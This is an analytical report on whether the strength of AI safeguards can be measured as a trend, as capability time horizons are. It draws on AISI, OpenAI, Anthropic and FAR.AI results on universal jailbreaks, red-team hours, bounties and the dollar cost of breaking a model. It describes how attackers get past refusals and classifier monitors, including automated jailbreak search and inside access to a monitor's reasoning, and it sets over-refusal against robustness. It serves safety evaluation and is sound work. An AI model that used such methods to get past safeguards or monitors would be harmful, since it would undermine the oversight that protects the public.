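# Can the Strength of AI Safeguards Be Tracked Over Time, as Capabilities Are?

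## What would a trend line for safeguards have to show?

A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Developers need safeguards because a model that helps a microbiologist fix a failed experiment could also help someone grow a pathogen, and a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for thieves. Companies, governments and academics test safeguards by attacking them, and publish the results in units that suit each test, such as hours of effort, dollars, or the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

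The capabilities of the same models have a tidier record, a trend line with a doubling time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, plots one for hacking skill, partly to help governments judge how fast they need to prepare. A matching line for safeguards would let governments check the common claim that safeguards lag behind capabilities. Whether anyone can draw one depends on what goes into the capability line and how much of that can be applied to safeguards.

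### Layers, jailbreaks and red teams

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous virus. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and it usually does. A separate program may also check the request before it reaches the model (an input filter), and another may check the answer before it reaches the user (an output filter). If the developer notices a customer making such requests repeatedly, it can restrict or ban their account. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes much the same safeguards, along with bounty programmes for people who report ways around them.

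In September 2026, OpenAI described the protections on its model Astra. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring across a user's conversations and applied a stricter refusal policy to accounts it assesses as higher risk. The two percentages measure only the model's own refusals, not how well the whole system, including filters and account rules, would withstand an attack.

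A monitor is a separate model or classifier that reads inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags the harmful ones. The filters in the virus example are monitors, and so is a program that watches the commands an AI agent issues.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work on a single question, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, though testers disagree on the exact threshold. Universal jailbreaks matter more because anyone with a serious project has many questions to ask. A red team is the people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. By the end of 2025, AISI's red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, although the expert effort required differed about forty-fold between two models released six months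 apart.

### How the capability line is made

The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed grading a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by the time a human expert needs. This length is called the model's time horizon. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which is usually much less.

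AISI applies the method to hacking. Its "narrow cyber suite" contains self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, such as by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its May 2026 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* METR also times people where it can, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

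The model then attempts every task, several times over (METR launches six runs per task), and the testers fit a curve to the successes and failures. In METR's version the chance of success falls with the logarithm of human time along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%.

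AISI uses the 80% level. It interprets one result to mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, so this limits effort), would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. That success rate is also an average, and results can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

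For the trend itself, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential to their horizons. On a logarithmic axis that is a straight line:

log₂ H(d) = a + d/T

H is the horizon of the best model released by date d, a is a constant, and T is the doubling time. METR chose the exponential curve after finding that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the data for models released from 2019 to early 2025 much worse. AISI calls its own fit an imperfect model and says it is not a forecast.

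AISI estimated T at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, with the second estimate counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trend lines. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

Progress probably did speed up, since other groups see the same thing, but some of the drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 may come from differences in measurement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* plotted cyber horizons from early 2023 to mid-2025, used experts' estimates for all its task lengths, and described 8 months as an upper bound. The February figure covers a later, shorter period, and AISI's May account of the suite has human timings for more than a third of the tasks.

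METR has published a newer doubling time, but AISI does not appear to have. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The safety research firm Lyptus Research separately tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

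| Estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Software | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |
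| METR's update, in Faisal | Software | to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

The last column follows arithmetically from the one before it. Changing the doubling time by a few months greatly changes where the line ends up a year later.

### How much weight the line can bear

This is about the best trend line the field has, so its faults are a guide to what a weaker one would suffer from.

AISI keeps its token limit at 2.5 million per task so that results from different years stay comparable, and concedes that this understates what the models can do. In its larger simulations it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was probably still improving at that point. By Lyptus's figures, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Changing that one setting made as much difference as about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus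 measured.

AISI can't simply remove the cap, because without it the models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. Even with the cap, the suite has almost no tasks hard enough to measure these models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and few of the six have human timings. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the cap. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures to show where success drops off, and when there are hardly any, the data barely constrain the upper end of the estimate.

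METR's task suite has the same ceiling problem, and METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the version it was using in May 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that its results depended more on choices in the analysis as the suite became saturated. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

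Building a harder test helps only temporarily, and lately not for long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and quotes the institute's chief executive saying that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. When results go from never to always within a few releases, the test can rank the models but can't show how fast they are improving.

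The small number of models also makes the trend line less certain. When AISI refitted its February line leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. AISI finds this reassuring, and it is reassuring about the direction of the trend. It is less so about the rate, because those doubling times imply growth of anywhere from about 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold per year.

The slope has proved more reliable than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the error changes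 the constant a in the equation for the line but not T. An error that grows or shrinks along the line would change T, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error with the available data, because METR's stronger testers may have done the harder tasks.

### What carries over to safeguards

The capability line works, to the extent that it does, because it has a fixed instrument, a meaningful unit, enough systems, and a stated uncertainty. A safeguards line would need all four. The capability line can't substitute for it. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² of 0.097).

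For a time horizon, a fixed instrument means the same tasks, token budget and scoring for every model. For a safeguard, the instrument is the attack. Two red-team results are comparable if the testers attacked the same layers with similar skill, tools, time and access to the system, stopped at the same point, and agreed beforehand on what would count as success. OpenAI's 59% and 91.5% partly meet these conditions, since the company reports both for what it presents as one set of evaluations, but we can learn little from them about the filters behind the model.

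Choosing a unit for a trend line is hard, even for capabilities. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale like a thermometer's, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for the AI barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold gain. Human hours are still a useful unit because readers know what an hour of expert work is, but equal steps on the chart aren't necessarily equal steps in ability.

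Hours of red-team effort have the same advantage and presumably the same flaw. Percentages are worse, because the trend depends on whether we count refusals or failures to refuse. OpenAI's refusal rate rose by about half, from 59% to 91.5%, while the share of requests that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Doubling times calculated from these two measures would be very different. The share that gets through is the one that matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

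There is no exact number of systems a trend line needs, but two are too few, because a line through two points always fits perfectly and leaves nothing to check it against. A capability trend can sensibly use the best model at each date, since it tracks what AI can now do, but someone planning harm can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the job. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems while others took specialists many hours to break, and that a single model could be well defended on biology and much weaker elsewhere. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to protect, because a user can remove the refusals and switch off the filters. On hacking tasks, those models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and AISI found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. A line through the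 best-defended systems would therefore show what developers can achieve when they try, but it would be a poor guide to the safeguards an attacker faces.

The chart also has to show uncertainty, including the uncertainty that arises when a test reaches its limit. The capability suites reach a limit when models solve every task, and a safeguard test reaches one when the testers run out of time before they find a break. The safeguard result is then censored, meaning that the safeguard held for at least the hours tested, and plotting it as an ordinary point will understate the protection.

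All of this is difficult, but it is the ordinary difficulty of measurement, and money and patience would help. What has no counterpart on the capability side is that the thing being measured has an opponent. A hacking exercise written in 2024 is the same exercise in 2026. It does not get harder because models have improved, and AISI can run an old model and a new one on it in the same week. Attackers and defenders respond to each other. Red teams learn from earlier breaks, and a trick that took a specialist days to invent may take the next person minutes to look up. In rough terms:

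log(hours to break) = log(strength of the safeguard) − log(skill of the attacker)

The slope of the plotted line is then the difference between how fast safeguards strengthen and how fast attackers improve. If safeguards became twice as strong every year and attackers twice as skilled, the hours would stay flat, and a reader could easily conclude that safeguards had not improved. A constant error in judging the testers' skill would not affect the slope, just as it doesn't with METR's human timings, but steady improvement in their skill would. Such improvement is to be expected from people who do this for a living and now have AI tools.

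Which trend matters depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to know whether the defences have improved needs them tested against an attacker whose skills and tools stay the same, while a minister who wants to know how safe the public is this year needs them tested against this year's attackers, using this year's tools.

Testing also changes the system being tested. When a red team reports a universal jailbreak, the developer tries to fix it, and AISI lists this process among the reasons some safeguards have improved. A published figure for how many hours a safeguard took to break may therefore describe a system that is no longer in use. With a downloadable model, by contrast, nobody can patch the copies already in circulation, so the safeguard stays the same while attackers keep learning.

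## How long does it take testers to break a model's safeguards?

Time to break is the safeguard measure that looks most like a time horizon. It is the number of hours of effort a red team spends before it finds a universal jailbreak. Few of these times are public, and most of those come from one team at AISI.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart during 2024–2025. It recorded how long an expert red-teamer needed to find a universal attack on each, meaning one that got the model to comply with a high share of the biological misuse requests it was trained to refuse. This took 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made them.

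The tester did different work in the two cases. Against the first system, the tester only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes is roughly how long it takes to try a known attack and confirm that it works. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, adds that the team already knew of this attack. Against the second system, the tester had to invent a new attack, and the seven hours is how long that research took.

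This is still a real improvement. When a system resists the published attacks, people have to come up with their own, which most can't do. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert did. Davies said that six months earlier, he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take seven hours to break.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the result as an increase over six months. That sounds like a rate, and the rate would be easy to calculate.

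### The trend those two results imply

Seven hours is 420 minutes, which is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. (AISI's forty-fold figure is the same ratio, rounded.) Following the same steps as for a capability trend:

doublings = log₂(420/10) ≈ 5.4

doubling time = 6 months / 5.4 ≈ 1.1 months

If this were right, safeguards would be improving about four times as fast as the hacking skills of the models they protect, which AISI estimated in February 2026 were doubling every 4.7 months. Breaking a leading model would take an expert about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, a year after the second system came out, and about 22 million hours a year after that. AISI does not draw this trend line, and these implausible results are a good reason not to.

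The 10-minute figure is the weakest part of the comparison because it excludes the hours someone spent inventing the attack on the first system. If the attack had never become public and AISI's tester had needed to work it out from scratch, the implied trend would depend almost entirely on how long the attack took to invent, which nobody recorded.

| Time to invent the first attack | Ratio to seven hours | Implied doubling time |
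|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (as measured) | 42 | 1.1 months |
| 1 hour | 7 | 2.1 months |
| 3.5 hours | 2 | 6 months |
| 7 hours | 1 | no improvement |

Search times also depend on luck. The simplest assumption is that a tester looking for a jailbreak has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, and under it search times vary a great deal. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break on average would be broken within the first hour about 13% of the time and would last more than 20 hours about 6% of the time. With only one search per system, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two systems' true average times runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. (The ratio of two such times, each divided by its own average, follows an F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom, and 39 is its 97.5th percentile.) An observed ratio of 42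 is therefore compatible with a true ratio of anything from 1.1 to about 1,600, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 17 days to more than four and a half years.

That calculation is generous because it assumes the two systems differ only in release date. If different companies made them, the gap may have little to do with time, since Davies found a roughly tenfold difference between recent models from different companies.

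An exponential curve may also be the wrong shape. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment by companies, such as in separate classifiers around the model. Adding a classifier brings most of its benefit on the first day. The hours needed to break the safeguards would then rise in steps, staying flat or slowly falling in between as attackers learn. From two measurements on either side of a step, we can calculate its height but not predict when the next one will come.

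### Later models

The next published time is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak elicited prohibited content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns.

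AISI's trends report covers models released up to October 2025, so GPT-5.5 came out roughly six months or more after the second of the two biology systems. Naively extending the trend would give a time to break of at least around 300 hours, but testers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

GPT-5.5's six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier times, because it is for hacking requests and they are for biology, which companies have defended hardest. Davies described one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak on biology and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. The six-hour result therefore doesn't show that the trend has collapsed, and there may never have been a trend. AISI does not appear to have published an equivalent time for the cyber safeguards of a 2025 model. If such a model would have taken ten minutes, six hours is a 36-fold improvement,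 but if it would have taken seven hours, cyber safeguards have got slightly worse. Even if the tests had otherwise matched, nobody could tell a six-hour safeguard from a seven-hour one with a single search of each.

The six-hour figure also may not apply to the released model. After AISI reported the jailbreak, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it then gave AISI had a configuration problem, and AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked. OpenAI reports that this final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak found in separate outside red-teaming campaigns. That is evidence that the patches stopped the attacks they were written for, but it is unknown how long the released model would have withstood a new attempt by AISI's experts.

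For GPT-5.6 Sol, the next major release, OpenAI and AISI went through several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round up to launch, often "within hours", and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expects that more testing would turn up similar ones. "Within hours" is too vague to show whether later rounds took longer than earlier ones. A record of the hours spent in each round would be better than any other data available, because it would cover one model and one team over a few weeks, with the safeguard as the main thing that changed.

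GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, looks stronger. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked it and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get past the company's policies and leave the model able to do the relevant tasks. OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent. OpenAI's own automated searches, however, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them.

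No time to break appears to be public for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| System | Type of request | Result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes | Attack already public |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | New attack |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | Final fix unverified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | Often "within hours" | Several rounds, inside access |
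| GPT-6 Astra | Mainly hacking | None found by four private groups | No hours given |

This table shows only that when AISI's experts have broken a well-defended system and published how long it took, it took them hours. Davies calls the time needed to break a system a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

### Anthropic's longer tests

Anthropic has mostly published a different kind of result, in which it invites many people to attack a system and reports the total hours they spent and whether anyone succeeded. It has done this several times since 2025 with related safeguards, so its tests are the closest thing to a series from a single developer.

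The safeguards, called constitutional classifiers, are input and output filters that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first big test, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype for a prize of up to $15,000. To win, a participant needed a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

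The prototype achieved this partly by refusing so many harmless requests and using so much computing power that it was unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures can't be paired with the 3,000 hours of protection, because the people in the two-month test attacked the prototype. The researchers assessed the later version mainly with automated attacks.

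In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the system online for about a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four cleared all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported on a redesigned system. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic. It needed a fortieth of the computing used by the baseline, a simpler classifier that reads the question and the answer together. That fraction compares two classifiers, so it can't be compared with the earlier 23.7%, which is a share of the computing needed to run the model itself.

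Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its new classifiers detect a request about hacking, the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless question trips the filter gets a weaker answer instead of none. An external bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, according to XOOMAR. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker claimed one soon after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

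This may be the strongest single result for any safeguard so far. AISI had broken every system it tested up to the end of 2025, but according to Anthropic, it took part in the Fable 5 testing and did not find a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic acknowledges that many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad, and the bounty result doesn't include a refusal rate to weigh against it.

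The refusal rate matters because any developer can make safeguards last longer by refusing more requests, and a filter that blocked every message would never break. The best evidence of progress in Anthropic's series is therefore that the redesigned classifiers survived well over a thousand hours of attack while refusing very little. It is harder to say how much they improved on the first generation, because the prototype survived for longer but refused ordinary users far more often, and no test put the same attackers against both.

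### When nobody finds a break

If a test ends before anyone breaks the safeguards, the result is censored, meaning it gives only a lower bound on the time needed to break them. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive, and the standard tools they use also apply here.

Assume again that testers have a constant chance of success per hour, and call the break rate λ. The probability of finding nothing in n hours is:

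P(no break in n hours) = e^(−λn)

If λ were high, a long run without a break would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given so clean a result less than 5% of the time, so we set the probability to 0.05 and solve:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 hours without a break, this gives an upper bound of about 3 breaks per 1,000 hours. The mean time to break is the inverse of the rate, so it is at least about 334 hours. If the true mean were shorter, testers would have been unlikely to go 1,000 hours without a break. The bound does not estimate the mean, which could be 400 hours or 400,000.

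The same method works when testers have broken the safeguards. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, as in the February 2025 demonstration, gives an upper bound of about 1.3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or a mean of at least 780 hours per jailbreak. If we count all four people who cleared every level, the bound on the mean drops to about 400 hours.

| Test | Pooled hours | Universal jailbreaks | Lower bound on mean hours to break |
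|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 3,000 | 0 | 1,001 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 780 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 1,700 | 0 | 567 |
| Fable 5 bounty | 1,000 | 0 | 334 |

A plot of the last column would show protection falling by two-thirds over a period when, by most accounts, it improved. In the three tests with no break, the column is the number of hours divided by three, so it reflects only how much testing the company paid for. Anthropic could double the Fable 5 figure by running the bounty for twice as long with the same safeguard, provided nobody broke it.

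A statistician could handle this properly by fitting a curve that treats each censored result as a lower bound. Estimating the curve reliably requires enough actual breaks, but Anthropic's series has one or four, depending on how a break is defined.

### Why a thousand hours is not always a thousand hours

In a bounty, some hours of testing are almost certainly more likely than others to produce a break, but the arithmetic above assumes that all are equally likely.

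Suppose a bounty produced no break in 1,000 hours, but people as good as AISI's experts worked only 20 of those hours, and everyone else had practically no chance. Only the 20 expert hours are then informative, so the lower bound on an expert's mean time to break is 20 divided by three, or just under seven hours. On these assumptions, the result can't rule out that the safeguard is no better than the one AISI broke in 2025. With 200 expert hours, the bound would be about 67 hours. We therefore can't interpret a pooled total without knowing who did the work.

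How the hours are divided among testers also matters. If finding an attack takes one person at least 20 hours of learning a particular system, ten people who spend a hundred hours each might find it, but a hundred people who spend ten hours each never will. Most participants probably also begin with the same well-known attacks, so the hundredth person's first hour mostly repeats the first person's. The chance of success per hour therefore isn't constant, and could rise as individuals learn or fall as the group runs out of easy ideas.

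Some direct evidence shows that an hour of one kind of testing can be worth far more than an hour of another. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards running and the best jailbreak from those searches, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark during the initial campaign, and 0% after OpenAI added further defences. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for the same model within hours. The two groups may have attacked different versions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's long automated search didn't rule out quick success by human testers.

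For the same reason, comparing AISI's seven hours with Anthropic's 1,000 doesn't show that safeguards improved more than a hundredfold. AISI's figure is the time an expert took to succeed, while Anthropic's is the combined time a mixed group spent without succeeding. AISI's record also overlaps with this series. Davies said his team had worked with Anthropic on constitutional classifiers and had found and helped fix a number of attacks.

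### What moves the clock when the safeguard stays the same

Even a single team that tested one system a year under strict rules would have trouble keeping its clock steady.

Testers get better over time, which hides some of the improvement in safeguards when results are compared across years. OpenAI prefers to work with the same outside groups across many launches, because they learn its policies and the quirks of its safeguards, build up techniques, and don't have to start from scratch each time. This surely helps them find weaknesses. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks too. Nobody can separate the testers' improvement from the safeguards' without an anchor model, an unchanged older system that the team attacks again each year.

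Staff changes could push the other way. If two of the best people on a small team leave, next year's safeguards will look stronger.

Better tools also shorten the time it takes to break a model, and they make it unclear when to start counting. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a team spends three months building such a tool, and the tool then breaks a new model in an afternoon, the time to break that model could be counted as an afternoon, as three months, or as three months divided among all the models the tool will ever break. An afternoon is the right figure for what an attacker who already has the tool can do, while three months is closer to what the first such attacker needed. Anyone publishing a series of these times would need to choose one way of counting and keep to it.

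Counting machine hours instead of human hours doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI put one measured portion of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra at 200,000 processor-hours, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers get more out of the same computing budget, so an hour of processor time in September achieved more than an hour in June.

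A larger prize should attract more skilled people and keep them trying for longer, so hours of testing in a well-paid bounty are probably better evidence of a safeguard's strength than hours in a poorly paid one. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype, and up to $25,000 in a bounty it opened in May 2025, around the time it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives participants little reason to report a partial success. Someone who finds a successful attack may also not report it if they would gain more than the prize by selling it to a criminal or keeping it secret, in which case the developer records more hours without a jailbreak.

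Inside access probably lets testers break safeguards much faster. During the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, OpenAI let AISI read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies it enforces, and see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker usually learns only that a message was blocked, while a tester who can see why can revise the next attempt with less guesswork. OpenAI says similar access to Astra makes discovery easier for its own red team. The size of the effect is unknown, since no one appears to have timed the same testers on the same system with and without this access.

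In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some of its defences and enforcement so that AISI could test the parts separately. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it leaves out some of what would slow down a real attacker, who may lose an account after sending enough suspicious messages and have to start again with a new one.

These conditions let experts break safeguards faster than equally skilled outsiders would, and they vary between companies and launches. OpenAI described the access it gave private testers for GPT-5.6 Sol as unprecedented. If it gives testers more access each year, they could need fewer hours to break its safeguards even as the safeguards improve. A company that showed testers nothing about its systems would look safer by this measure.

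## How is the cost of a jailbreak estimated in dollars?

Hours of red-teaming are hard to compare because they depend heavily on who does the work. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit in Berkeley, partly avoids this problem by running the same prepared attacks against every model and calculating the cost. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by cost to break, the estimated amount an attacker spends before finding a universal jailbreak.

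### How FAR.AI tests a model

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, and the team tried 1,500. A program drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from building blocks that tend to work.

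Each attack carries a harmful request. The team wrote 360 of these requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half are technical questions that outside specialists reviewed, and half are simpler and openly malicious. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%), as judged by an automated grader that makes some errors. The models only answer chat messages in this test, so the hacking results cover harmful answers, not break-ins by an AI agent.

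Running every attack on every request against four models would take 2.16 million prompts. To save money, the team filters the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain. An attack must first work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Only attacks that pass both stages are tried on all 72 requests. The filter should discard few good attacks, since one that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

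### What it cost to break each model

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing the money spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks found gives an average of about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the attacks, random or expert-guided, was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues give a lower bound on the cost for those two, about $14,200.

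These averages depend much less on luck than the hours in AISI's tests do, because they come from dozens of successes. If we hold total spending fixed, the 95% confidence intervals are about $45 to $75 for Grok and $175 to $440 for Gemini.

Expert guidance made attacks much more effective. Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 77% were universal in at least one domain against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, expert-guided attacks mostly succeeded more often where random attacks did too (Spearman's ρ of 0.93). This suggests that cheap random testing is a decent guide to where a model is weak, though it understates the extent of the weakness.

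Developing an attack on Grok that works in at least one domain costs $58 on average. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), mistakenly describes that amount as enough to develop an attack that works in every domain, although nobody found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Gemini had none in biology either. Gemini and Grok both have a biology filter that rejects most harmful requests before the model starts to answer. When the team sent its biology requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's filter stopped at least 97% and Grok's at least 80%, but both models blocked almost no hacking or explosives requests at this stage. Other defences can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected under 3% of the chemical requests this early, but its other safeguards still held. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests without a jailbreak when the team asked up to ten times, so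 the cost of finding a jailbreak for those was zero.

The team also tested an earlier model from each of three companies. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many for the newer model or more, and random search found more for it overall. The comparison is useful because the team ran the same attacks on both models within a few weeks. It shows that the company strengthened its safeguards in one domain while the others stayed about as weak or got worse. A single trend line for Grok's safeguards across all domains would have hidden the improvement in biology.

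FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out, but no one seems to have reported dollar figures for newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers that model, but it gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds rather than a cost.

### The formula

Averages like $58 have a drawback that Timm and colleagues point out themselves. An attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea. They therefore also estimate what it would cost to find just one:

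cost to break ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

A candidate is one of the combined attacks, and an attempt is one use of it on one harmful request. Written out, with the default settings, the formula is:

cost = c × (N/W × R) × [8 + s × (103 − 8)]

**Price per attempt** (c) is the average fee the company charges to process one attempt. It depends on the token price and the number of tokens the model uses, so a model that reasons at length before refusing costs more to attack.

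The number of **candidates tried** depends on how common working jailbreaks are. N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number the attacker could expect to pass all the checks. If 20 in 1,000 would pass, the attacker has to try about 50 to find one.

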